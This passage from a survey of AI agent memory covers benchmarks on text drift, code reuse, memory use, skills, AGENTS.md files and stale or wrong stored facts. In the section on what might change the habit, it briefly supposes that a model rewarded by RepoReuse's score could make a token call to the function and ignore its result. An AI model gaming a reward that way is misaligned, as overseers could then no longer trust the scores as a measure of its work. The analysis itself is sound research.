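The newest model in the test dates from March 2026, and later ones may well do better. OpenAI's best score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. *DocOps* (July 2026), a benchmark of document work, shows that the harness can also matter a great deal. Several open models did much better with a general-purpose harness called Terminus-2 than with a fixed set of document tools. Even with Terminus-2, Qwen3.6-27B passed only 47.6% of the tasks, and the best combination of model and harness was far from reliable. Agents had particular trouble keeping track of a document's state over many dependent steps, which DELEGATE-52 also tests.

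### Paraphrasing the same text again and again

DELEGATE-52 asks for exact edits. A model that paraphrases has more freedom, and its small changes can add up in one direction.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had five models paraphrase medical text repeatedly and compared the results with the original. With each round, a larger share of the passages sounded more certain than the original. The share that sounded less certain hardly grew, so the errors did not cancel out. Setting the temperature to zero made the distortion 9% to 20% worse.

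If the same thing happened in the booking agent's notes, "we hope to deliver on day 26" could become "delivery is on day 26", and the agent would have a record of a promise it never made.

Earlier work found general drift when models rewrote text repeatedly. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles, with the aim of keeping the full meaning. Similarity to the original fell quickly, and it fell faster when the text passed between different models. Some of that decline is harmless, because a paraphrase is supposed to use different words. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) is more worrying because it tested human readers. Readers found text that had passed between models 100 times more polished and credible than the original, but they got less accurate facts from it.

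*CHASE* (2026) had models rewrite documents over 15 rounds to improve their search ranking. It checked each rewrite against the version just before it for invented facts and for missing quotations or citations. The share that passed rose from 90.3% to 96.4%. This shows that the models did not become more careless as the rounds went on, but the documents could still have lost more of their original content with each round. A document that lost one quotation in round 3 and another in round 9 could still pass in every other round.

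### Consequences for the three views

A harness with version history would have scored 100 in DELEGATE-52, because every second instruction asked the model to rebuild a document that had existed one step earlier, and the harness could have restored the stored copy. Real requests can rarely be met this way. The owner who wants a new clause in the rental terms, for example, needs a version that has never existed.

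The safety of a stored copy also depends on how the agent updates it. Unlike reading the terms file, a careless rewrite can change it for every later reader. Rewriting the whole file carries a further risk if someone else is working on it. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a paper in order to change its title. A co-author then revises a section, and that revision is lost when the agent writes back the full text it read earlier.

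Their system, RevGuard, has a model draw up a contract before each edit. The contract names the version of the document, the files that may change, the maximum number of changed lines, and passages that must survive. Ordinary code then refuses any edit that breaks it. To test this, Chen and colleagues planted faults in edits to scientific documents, such as the removal of a protected section, and counted how many reached the final version:

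| | Tasks completed | Planted faults in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file replacement | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch without a contract | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Git's automatic merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Edit under a contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |

Git handled all 36 cases where the only problem was that someone else had changed the document. It let through many of the other faults because it checks whether two sets of changes overlap and has no information about which changes the user wanted. The contracts worked well on these small edits, but they can be too strict. In a separate trial, contracts written by the researchers led to 44 of 48 tasks being completed, compared with 46 of 48 for contracts written by a model.

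Regenerating from a specification keeps mistakes in one version from passing into the next. If the agent writes its delivery program afresh from the same specification every month, the new program may have faults of its own, but it won't have those accumulated over twenty edits. This works only while the specification stays intact, and the agent may have to edit that too. Models preserved Python code almost perfectly but prose badly, so their edits may do less damage to the code that supporters of regeneration consider disposable than to the specification they want to protect.

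An agent that repeatedly summarises its own record is the most exposed to these losses, because each summary starts from the last one. The DELEGATE-52 scores don't carry over directly, since a summary is supposed to leave things out, but the finding that losses are rare and severe fits the context collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw. Their remedy of adding separate entries is a form of targeted edit. A harness could also use it in compaction, with ordinary code copying the line "refund window: 14 days" into each new summary while the model summarises the rest of the history.

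## Whether agents reuse the work they have stored

A stored line or function helps only if the agent uses it. Suppose that on day 4 the booking agent writes a function, `refund_due`, that calculates a customer's refund. On day 20 it builds a cancellation page that needs the same calculation. It can call `refund_due` or write the calculation again in the new page. If it writes the calculation again, both versions may pass every test that day. But if the owner later starts charging for late cancellations, the agent may update one version and miss the other. A customer's refund would then depend on which page she used.

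The agent may never come across `refund_due`, which is a *failure to find*, or it may read the function and write its own anyway, which is a *failure to use*. Better search can help only with a failure to find.

### Five turns in one code library

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, built a benchmark called RepoReuse that separates the two. It consists of 75 chains of tasks, set in five established Python libraries. Each chain has five turns, which work like this:

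1. The agent starts a fresh session and receives a requirement for new functions, usually three. From turn 2, the requirement also lists the functions the agent wrote in earlier turns, says what each one does, and encourages the agent to reuse them. It never names the library's own functions that would help.
2. The agent explores the library and writes a new file.
3. Hidden tests, about 11 per turn, check what the new functions do.
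4. The file stays in the library for the next turn, whether or not it passed.

Each turn also has a reference solution, which a model wrote and software checked. From turn 2, the reference calls on average 1.9 of the library's functions and 2.4 functions from earlier turns. These are the targets that the agent could have reused. If $T$ is the set of targets in a turn, then

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{|\{f \in T : \text{the new code calls } f\}|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{f \in T : \text{the agent reads } f\}|}{|T|}.$$

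Reading a single line of a function's body during the turn is enough to count towards recall.

Ma and colleagues count a target as reimplemented if the agent's new code doesn't call the target but calls at least 80% of the functions that the target calls. They ignore Python's built-in functions and any target that calls fewer than three other functions. For example, if `refund_due` called five functions, a cancellation page that called four of them but not `refund_due` itself would count as a reimplementation. They count a chain as duplicated from its first reimplementation onward.

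They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each in two harnesses. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. That made 3,000 turns in all. These are the averages across the eight combinations:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets that the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
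| Library targets that it called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Its own earlier functions that it called | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Chains with a reimplementation so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The drop in the third row occurs because agents read their stored work but don't use it. Every combination read at least 98.9% of the targets it had written itself, and the requirement also listed them. In one chain, DeepSeek wrote a function at turn 4 that centred a column of numbers within groups. At turn 5 it needed the same operation and read the whole function, but then wrote the logic again. Its file passed all ten tests but was 262 lines long, compared with 68 for the reference.

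By contrast, agents were reading far fewer of the library targets by turn 5 but still calling almost as many. They were probably copying calls from their own earlier code, so an agent doesn't always need to reread a function to reuse it.

A constant rate of reimplementation would also produce the steep rise in duplicated chains. If 13.8% of the chains without a reimplementation gained one in each turn, the share after five turns would be $1 - (1 - 0.138)^5$, or 52.4%, slightly more than Ma and colleagues measured. The fall in self-reuse is better evidence that agents become more prone to reimplementing code, although the later tasks may also have offered less obvious opportunities for reuse. Some missed reuse may be reasonable, since a good solution needn't call every function that the reference solution calls.

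The models differed a lot in how much of their earlier code they reused. In OpenCode, DeepSeek called 86.4% of the functions it had already written, and GPT-5.6 Terra called 67.0%. DeepSeek also solved the most turns, but pass rates barely changed from turn to turn as duplicates accumulated, so a team watching only the tests would not have noticed the duplication.

### A list of functions or the full source

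Ma and colleagues then varied the information in the requirement about the agent's earlier work. They used Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode and kept the agent's earlier files in the library throughout.

| What the requirement included | Own functions called | Library targets read | Turns that passed every test | Chains with a reimplementation by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier turns | 30.0% | 55.5% | 30.4% | 89.3% |
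| A list of earlier functions | 67.8% | 35.1% | 30.4% | 69.3% |
| The full source of earlier files | 29.2% | 38.5% | 27.7% | 94.7% |

The agent had the full source in its context and didn't need to search for anything, yet it reused its own work no more than an agent with no notes did. It seems to have treated the code as something to rewrite.

The comparison doesn't establish that a short index works better than the full source code, because the index also came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse the functions, and the source code did not. All three versions of the notes did contain a general instruction to find and reuse existing modules where sensible. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the index from the effect of the added sentence. Including the same sentence with the full source code would have helped to separate them. The comparison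 also covers only one model in one harness.

With the list, however, the agent opened only 13.5 files per turn instead of 27.7, and its reuse of the library's own functions fell from 58.9% to 50.5%. Similarly, an index of the booking agent's functions might help the agent find `refund_due` but make it less likely to discover a useful function missing from the index.

### Redundant code in other projects

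In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) found that redundancy grew in programs that agents built from scratch. Each of their 36 problems has three to eight stages. At every stage, the agent receives a new specification and its previous code, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specification describes only what the program must do, so the agent decides how to organise the code.

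In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of the seven command-line options it had to support, instead of a single shared function. The program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Across all the problems, duplicated code grew by 96%, and the share of lines that were either duplicated or needlessly wordy rose in 75.5% of runs.

That score averaged 0.44 for agents and 0.19 for 473 human-led Python projects. Agents' scores also rose about seven times as fast per step, but this comparison is rough because each agent step adds a feature to a small new program, while a step in a human project's history can be any size.

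Agents' changes also tend to be longer than the original code. In *LoopsBench*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 112 long programming tasks and compared the parts they completed with the original code. The agents' changes were 1.58 to 2.54 times as long, depending on the harness. Much of the extra length came from comments, restyling and rewritten blocks, so not all of it was duplication.

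Human reviewers may not stop redundant code from building up. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) examined pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. Those from AI agents contained more code that did the same job as other code but was written differently. Reviewers still responded to them less negatively than to pull requests from people.

Until a program is regenerated, every change to its refund rules has to be made in every copy of the code that applies them. Supporters of disposable code might not mind such duplicates in a program they plan to regenerate.

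### Memories that agents receive and don't use

The same gap appears when the stored artifact is a fact or a piece of advice. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 attempts by a GPT-6 Luna agent to fix real software bugs with the help of a memory system. The study tested three memory systems, one in two versions. A model then judged whether each memory that reached the agent was relevant, whether it told the agent anything new, and whether the agent's later actions showed any sign of it.

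Most of the memories were irrelevant. Of the relevant ones, the agent left between 51% and 80% unused, depending on the system. Many of the unused memories contained information that was new to the agent, so repetition can't fully explain why it didn't use them. But the judge may have missed some uses. If a memory contained an instruction to run the tests and the agent ran them, the judge counted the memory as used only if something specific linked the two.

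The agent solved 73.0% of the bugs without memory, and no memory system changed that by more than 0.4 percentage points. In the 714 cases where the agent did act on a memory, the memory helped in 421, did harm in 16 and made no difference in 64. The judge couldn't determine the effect in the other 213.

One version of the Mem0 system also offered a memory shared across all the projects. The agent had to request this memory, and in 2,000 attempts it never did. The bugs came from 12 separate projects, so the shared memory might not have helped much, but the agent couldn't have known that without checking it.

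Memory matters far more when the agent can't work out the answer. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested agents on tasks that required facts from earlier sessions, such as the partial refund a customer had agreed to. They checked that agents couldn't get these facts from the later task or from a tool. Agents without memory completed none of the tasks, while agents with memory completed 55% to 100% of the simplest ones, depending on the memory system and the type of work.

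Agents didn't always use the information they had. In tasks where a fact had changed, a search-based memory gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct value 55 times, and the model acted on it 30 of those times. The search often returned the old value as well, so in some of these failures the model confused the two. Even with a complete transcript of earlier sessions, the model left out at least one fact up to half the time in tasks that needed several. The software that detected these failures slightly overcounted them. GPT-4.1 mini is also an old model, so current agents may do better.

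*Mem2ActBench* (2026) found that stronger memory systems missed less of the evidence an agent needed, so a larger share of the remaining errors came from agents not using evidence they had received. Even in the strong systems, failure to find the evidence was still the most common error.

### Skills that agents can open

A *skill* is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and examples. The harness typically shows the agent a short description, and the agent opens the folder if the skill looks useful. For example, the booking agent might have a skill for preparing its quarterly tax return.

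*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, such as analysing scientific data and investigating security breaches. Skills that people had selected and checked raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, object that many of these skills fit their tasks too closely. One task asks which days a set of river stations flooded. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds, and supply code for counting the days. Liu and colleagues therefore made the skills progressively harder to find and less well matched to the task. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 tasks, with three runs each:

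| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Skills made for the task, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| The same skills, with the agent free to choose | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search of about 34,000 skills that included them | 40.1% |
| The same search without them | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

When Claude was free to choose, it loaded all the relevant skills in only 49% of runs. Leaving the choice to Claude lowered its pass rate by about four points, though a difference that small could partly be chance. Kimi K2.5 loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude. Ordering Kimi to load every skill didn't improve its results, so its difficulty was in using the skills once they were loaded.

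*SkillsBench* also found that agents usually opened at least one relevant skill and that many failures happened after that point. This is compatible with the results for Claude, because an agent can open one useful skill and overlook two others.

Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. *SkillsBench* tested this in three combinations by having the agent write skills and then attempt the task with them, and pass rates fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent so much effort writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some followed confident but incorrect instructions. According to *SoK* (2026), an earlier version of the benchmark found a loss of only 1.3 points, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the set-up.

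This is a narrow test of self-written records. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agents wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately. They mostly wrote down what they already knew, whereas a note that the owner rejected automatic refunds adds something the model couldn't work out later. Models can also produce better skills with the help of automatic optimisation. In *Skill∞* (2026), skills optimised this way reached a pass rate of 60.7% on SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4% for human-selected skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills the model wrote without optimisation.

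### Guidance files in repositories

Many repositories contain an AGENTS.md file, which gives coding agents an overview of the project and instructions for working on it. The harness loads the file automatically, so the agent doesn't have to find it. For teams that treat the repository as the system of record, this file is often the first thing an agent reads.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested such files with four combinations of model and harness. They used 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. Files written by models slightly lowered the share of tasks solved, and files written by developers raised it by 2.4%, but both differences could have been due to chance. Model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%.

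The agents followed the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. Agents with a file also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the extra cost. The overviews were less useful, because agents took about as many steps to reach the relevant code with them as without them. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for and reread the guidance file when the text was already in its context.

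Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to requirements that an agent can't learn from the rest of the repository. The customer ID format would qualify if a partner company depended on it, but a list of folders would not, since the agent can already see them. The tests measured whether the code worked, so they could have missed some of the value of following a project's conventions.

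### What might change the habit

A short index is the most promising change so far, at least for an agent's own code. The list in RepoReuse more than doubled self-reuse, although the encouragement that came with it may explain some of the increase. The AGENTS.md results suggest that an index should describe what each function does as well as how the project is laid out. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) suggests that both the presence and the form of a memory matter. It found that adding Mem0 raised the rate at which GPT-4o mini acted on a user's stored preferences from 16.3% to 54.6%.

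Orlanski and colleagues also tested instructions, giving three GPT models a prompt that listed kinds of wordy and overcomplicated code to avoid. The prompt reduced the models' average redundancy scores by 27.5% to 35.6%. But redundancy generally kept growing from stage to stage, and GPT-5.5 passed every test at only 9.2% of stages, down from 14.8%. A specific instruction to use `uv` worked much better than this general advice. That suggests telling the booking agent to "call `refund_due` for every refund" instead of asking it to avoid duplication, but nobody in these studies compared the two kinds of instruction directly.

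None of these studies trained a model with a reward for reuse. If RepoReuse's score were the reward, a model could learn to call `refund_due`, ignore the result and do its own calculation, because the score gives credit for any call to a target. A reward that also penalised duplicated logic would be harder to cheat.

Automatic duplicate checks are easier to try because the software already exists. A harness could scan each change for code that resembles an existing function, show the agent both versions, and ask it to reuse the old one or explain why it can't. Orlanski and colleagues measured duplication after every stage but didn't show the agents the scores, so they didn't test whether this feedback would help. A check would also miss some duplicates, since two functions can do the same job with very different code.

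Another option is to take the choice away from the model. Liu and colleagues did this for reading by ordering the model to load every skill, which produced a small gain for Claude and none for Kimi. Rosen and Rosen's graph went further, because the harness restored stored results and the model could not rewrite them. The booking agent's harness could do the same for refunds, with a payment tool that accepts only a booking number, runs `refund_due` and pays the amount returned.

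## When the stored copy is out of date or wrong

A payment tool that always runs `refund_due` will pay the wrong amount every time if the owner changes the refund policy and nobody updates the function. This is the main argument against plain retrieval. If the stored copy is out of date or was wrong from the start, an agent that fetches it repeats the mistake until someone corrects it, whereas an agent that works out the answer afresh may get it wrong once and right the next time.

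### Memory that does worse than none

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks. Partway through, the tool that had been working became the wrong choice, and the agent was not told. In the phase after the change, an agent that kept records of all its past successes chose correctly 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. Keeping only the latest success for each kind of task also gave 21.0%, because the old record stayed in place until the agent succeeded with a different tool.

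Their system, TEPA, gives each record a key that identifies its subject, and counts the results that support it ($s$) and contradict it ($f$). It estimates the record's reliability as

$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}.$$

TEPA stops using a record if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five results. This rule alone would react slowly, since a record with 40 successes would need 95 failures to fall below 0.3. TEPA therefore also drops a record whose recent success rate is below 34%, once it has at least three results. Dropped records go into an archive, where an operator can still read them, and they can return to use if they become correct again. After the change, TEPA chose correctly 95.0% of the time, but only 21.1% of the time when Zhou and colleagues stopped it from dropping records.

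An append-only log is therefore safe to keep, as long as the harness doesn't present every entry to the agent as current. But a program with fixed rules made the choices in this simulation, so the figures don't show how often a language model would follow a stale record. In a similar test with customer preferences, a version of TEPA avoided the damage but did no better overall than an agent with no memory.

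Zhou and colleagues used a language model to answer a set of questions about facts that changed. It answered 58.3% correctly with every version available and 89.0% with TEPA, but keeping only the latest version also gave 89.0%. TEPA scored only 4.0% on questions that required combining several facts. On very long histories it scored 0%, compared with 35.0% for the store that kept everything in use.

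Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how one outdated fact affects language models' answers. They gave each model four numbered statements, the current fact and three unrelated ones, and told it that higher numbers replace lower ones. Replacing one unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the fact cut accuracy over 74 questions from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the models gave the obsolete answer.

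Some of this damage may come from the choice of facts. The updates were invented and often contradicted common knowledge. One replaced Pierre Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models' training favoured the obsolete answer. Training wouldn't favour a 14-day refund window over a 21-day one in the same way. Both models are also small, and the larger one was much less affected.

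When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on search results from 64 tokens to 512, Qwen2.5's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the results always included the current fact.

### Why search can't pick out the current version

Suppose the booking agent's notes contain "The courier charges £40 for island deliveries" from day 3 and "The courier charges £55 for island deliveries" from day 15. On day 20 it searches for "What does the courier charge for island deliveries now?" Many memory systems answer such a search by converting each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and ranking the notes by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the question's:

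$$\mathrm{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}.$$

Both notes mention the courier, the charge and the islands, so both score highly. The only fact that differs between them is the price, which the question doesn't contain. Small, incidental differences in wording decide which note ranks first, and the date doesn't affect the ranking unless the system adds it.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested this on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Similarity search put an outdated version first for 53.0% of them. Murshed then gave the top five results to a model and compared several repairs. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

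| How the system chose the results | Current version came first | Correct answers without dates | Correct answers with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| The same, with the top two reordered by date | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| New versions overwrite old ones | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Reordering the results doubled how often the current version came first, but the first model's answers got worse because the old versions were still in its context and it couldn't identify the newest. A second model, GLM-4.6, improved slightly, from 61.1% to 67.7%. Showing the year beside each statement solved most of the problem for both models with almost no overhead.

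Overwriting worked with or without dates, but the system has to recognise that two statements describe the same fact. The version in the table looked for a person's or organisation's full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", it put the current statement first only 16.9% of the time. A matcher that handled partial names reached 71.4%, and 83.1% when Murshed applied it to the questions as well as the stored statements.

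Dates on stored information help only if they are correct. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a current value, such as a meeting room, alongside a stale note with a different value. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain stale note. In the hardest version of the test, which made the note look newer than the current value, it followed the note every time, while the smallest model did so 63% of the time. Larger models read dates more accurately, which probably made them more likely to be misled by false ones. A date one day newer was enough to cause most of the harm.

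The booking agent could create this problem even if every date is accurate. If it copies the £40 charge into a summary on day 19, the summary will be newer than the day 15 note with the correct price. The harness should therefore compare the dates the courier's prices took effect, or the versions of its price list, and ignore when the agent last wrote the prices down.

Hu and Ramachandran also compared labelling the conflicting items with removing the stale one. Given both items without labels, the 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly 41% of the time. This rose to 95% when each item had an accurate source and date, and to 100% when the stale item was removed. The corresponding figures for the smallest model were 49%, 79% and 95%. A harness that resolves the conflict before passing anything to the model is therefore safer than one that relies on the model to resolve it, though the difference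 may be small for today's strongest models.

### Conclusions that outlast their source

Correcting a fact doesn't correct the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. If the booking agent worked out a £60 delivery charge from the courier's old price, the £60 will stay in its notes after it updates the price.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored its conclusions as it went. Each wrong fact was corrected 20 steps after it arrived. The assistant then answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly when the outdated conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6% when the researchers removed it.

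Accuracy fell more on public test questions that required looking up one fact to find the next. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 92.1% correctly when it had stored no intermediate conclusions, but 55.3% when it had stored one that a later update made wrong. DeepSeek fell from 97.4% to 76.3%. Storing conclusions that were still valid did not lower accuracy.

The usual remedy is *invalidation by dependency*, which applies the method of Rosen and Rosen's graph to individual conclusions. When a fact changes, the harness follows the recorded links and has the agent recalculate everything that depends on that fact.

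But only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair in the simulation. Suppose the agent concludes that it can deliver a generator on day 26 because the van is free, a repaired generator is back in stock, and there is also a spare. If it then learns that the repair isn't finished, the conclusion still holds because it can deliver the spare instead.

Chae and colleagues use this to reduce the number of links a harness must record. They define a *certificate* as a set of inputs that is enough to guarantee the conclusion, whatever the other inputs turn out to be. If $f$ is the rule, $x$ the inputs and $S$ the certificate, then

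$$f(x_S, z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible value } z \text{ of the other inputs.}$$

The van and the spare form a certificate for delivery on day 26. If the harness records only those two links, bad news about the repair doesn't trigger a recalculation. If a customer rents the spare, the agent recalculates the conclusion from all its inputs, including the state of the repair. Chae and colleagues prove that stored conclusions stay consistent with the corrected facts under this scheme, as long as the rules and dependencies don't change, the agent calculates each conclusion correctly, and every conclusion has links to a certificate.

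A language model asked to list the inputs that supported each conclusion recorded only about half of the dependencies in the longest chains of reasoning. The recorded dependencies still led to 95% to 100% of the conclusions that needed repair, whereas the same number chosen at random led to about two-thirds. The agent also did 44% fewer recalculations than if it had followed every dependency.

However, asking DeepSeek to list the inputs took about 102,000 tokens per run and saved about 2,500 tokens of recalculation. A program that already knows the rule can record the links with almost no extra computation. The model's lists also depended on which inputs the search returned. When the search left out a quarter of the relevant inputs, the model's links reached only 80% of the conclusions that needed repair.

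*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind *truth maintenance systems* to agent memory. AI researchers built these systems in the late 1970s to record the reasons for each belief and withdraw the belief when those reasons no longer held. PACMI marks records instead of deleting them. If the courier raises its price, the old price becomes "superseded", a delivery charge based on it becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used that charge becomes "historical only". The agent then gives these records less weight when answering questions about the present.

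PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Most of its advantage came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact. Without that check, it scored 83%. Turning off the part that follows dependencies raised errors only from 3 to 11, which could have been chance. Each case had six memories and the model could read five entries at once, so it nearly always saw the new evidence even without that part. PACMI made four times as many extra model calls as the other methods that update their records. Wang and colleagues supplied the dependencies by hand.

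PACMI's labels, like Springdrift's fading confidence, would need an exception for commitments. If the agent has quoted a customer £60 for delivery, a change in the courier's price doesn't make that quote merely historical.

### Limits that agents don't recheck

An agent with a long memory can't reopen the source of everything it has stored, so it has to choose what to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories and let them open the records behind two of them. According to one memory, a targeted discount had lost customers and the company must not use it again. In half the cases, a later record had withdrawn that finding, and any agent that opened the source would see the correction. The agents then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, which made the discount tempting.

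Six Claude and GPT models, including Claude Opus 5, checked this memory, which contained a prohibition, in 20.1% of runs. When the prohibition was out of date, they still followed it in 77.3% of runs. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the text, they checked the memory 66.9% of the time, so the agents seem to have treated a firmly worded limit as settled.

The models usually used the correction once they saw it. When the harness replaced one of the agent's two choices with the record behind the prohibition, the share of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 22.7% to 96.7%. Ten more models, most of them from other companies, improved by 62 points on average. However, this harness had information about which record mattered, which a real harness would lack.

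Nakayashiki also tried remedies that don't require this knowledge. Adding the date of the latest source record to each memory had no clear effect, but telling the agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of their options raised the number of correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. That instruction may help less elsewhere, because in this test the outdated limit applied to the option that the situation favoured. When agents could open four records instead of two, they checked the prohibition in 88.7% of runs, so the problem is worse when they can open fewer records.

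These experiments give a reason for a harness to open the source automatically whenever an agent's next action depends on a stored limit. They don't show how often stored limits go out of date in practice.

### Copies that were wrong from the start

Checking for a newer version won't catch a mistake in the original copying. The University of Texas lecture *Representation choices become maintenance constraints* describes a vision model that turned a chart from a systems research paper into a table. In the table, one system's results were consistently 15% to 40% lower than another's. A reviewing agent used the table to argue that the gap opened at high load, and a second agent, answering questions about the paper, claimed a 14.7% throughput advantage. A person who looked at the chart saw two noisy lines that overlapped throughout.

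The two agents' agreement was not evidence that they were right, because both had read the same file. The file had no link to the chart, so neither agent could easily discover the mistake. The table was not out of date, since the chart had never changed.

Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, found that such mistakes are common and make wrong answers more likely. Spencer generated the lives of fictional people from a script, had agents build memories from their emails and chats, and compared the memories with the script. Agents failed 24.2% of questions about facts they had stored incorrectly or not at all, compared with 1.6% for facts they had stored properly. Difficult facts may be harder both to store and to answer questions about, which would explain part of the gap. The better of two methods for writing memories halved the number of errors but used about 4.6 times as many tokens,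 and it still lost or distorted about 15% of the facts.

A system can also store a correct fact in the wrong place. In one of Spencer's tests, the system filed a permanent allergy under a person's current state of health, and a note about a passing cold later replaced it. Every update followed the rules, but the system lost the record of the allergy. The booking agent could make the same mistake by filing "this customer must not receive petrol generators" as a note on the customer's latest order.

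Extracting facts with a language model may let in more bad data than using a simple program. When Mishra and Mishra added outdated records to an agent's history, a memory system that extracted facts with a language model appeared to degrade more than one that searched the text for fixed patterns, because the patterns didn't match many of those records. The effect was too uncertain to rely on.

### Keeping the old version without using it

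Deleting or overwriting a stale record removes it from the model's view but destroys the history. In Wang and colleagues' test, a system that had a model rewrite memories in place correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past, while PACMI correctly answered all of them.

A *supersession link* marks the old record as replaced and points to the new one. This keeps the history, as an append-only log does, but the booking agent would normally read only the current refund window.

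Marking a fact as outdated doesn't help if the search ignores the mark. Murshed tested Graphiti, a memory system that marks outdated facts as invalid, and found that it had marked 157 of 179 correctly. But its default search ignored the marks and put the current version first for only 34.7% of facts. Using the marks raised this to 83.3%. A recent version of Mem0, another memory system, stopped comparing new memories with old ones when storing them.

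Systems that let a model clean up the store can also remove too much. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes the stored facts most similar to each new one. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, the rebuilt system ranked the current version first for 95.3% of facts. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement hadn't mentioned, and the search returned no version for 13.3% of the test facts.

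Even when the agent needs the history, how the harness presents it affects the agent's accuracy. Spencer compared two formats. One listed the old and new versions as separate entries, and the other wrote the old value into the current record, as in "21 days, which replaced 14 days on day 12". Agents answered 72 of 81 questions about past values correctly with separate entries and 79 of 81 with the combined record.

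Supersession links protect against later changes, but an agent can detect a bad copy only by checking it against the original material. The Texas lecture recommends separating the source, the versions that models generate from it, the decision to accept a version, and the page or document that displays it. The source never changes, new versions and decisions are added to the record without erasing anything, and the display can be rebuilt at any time.

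The lecture describes a case without this separation. A library of 204 research papers could store only one caption per figure, so when someone ran a new model over it, the new captions replaced about 2,100 existing ones. The software reported success, and nobody noticed the drop in quality for two days.

Raw records are easy to store but take many tokens to read. In Spencer's nine-week test, a model that read a person's entire history correctly answered 160 of 162 questions about the early weeks. The accuracy of a fixed-size memory on such questions fell from 96.3% to 72.2% as it discarded old material. The best memory system combined a complete store with a short summary and a search for each question. By week nine, it read about half as many tokens per question as the model that read the full history. Which of the two was more accurate depended on the model that graded the answers.

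### An illustration of when checking pays

A simple calculation shows how these costs compare. The numbers below are made up for illustration. Suppose fetching a stored artifact costs 1 unit, regenerating it costs 20, and acting on a wrong one costs 200. Regeneration produces a wrong result 5% of the time, and a share $s$ of the stored copies is stale. The expected costs are

$$\text{fetch: } 1 + 200s, \qquad \text{regenerate: } 20 + 0.05 \times 200 = 30.$$

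Fetching and regenerating are equally efficient when $s = 29/200$, meaning 14.5% of copies are stale. Fetching is more efficient below that rate, and regenerating is more efficient above it.

Now suppose the harness can also check whether a copy is current, for example by comparing its version number with the source's. The check costs 2 and is always right. The agent uses the copy if it is current and regenerates it otherwise, so the expected cost is

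$$1 + 2 + 30s.$$

| Share of copies that are stale | Fetch | Regenerate | Fetch and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 30 | 3 |
| 5% | 11 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 14.5% | 30 | 30 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 101 | 30 | 18 |

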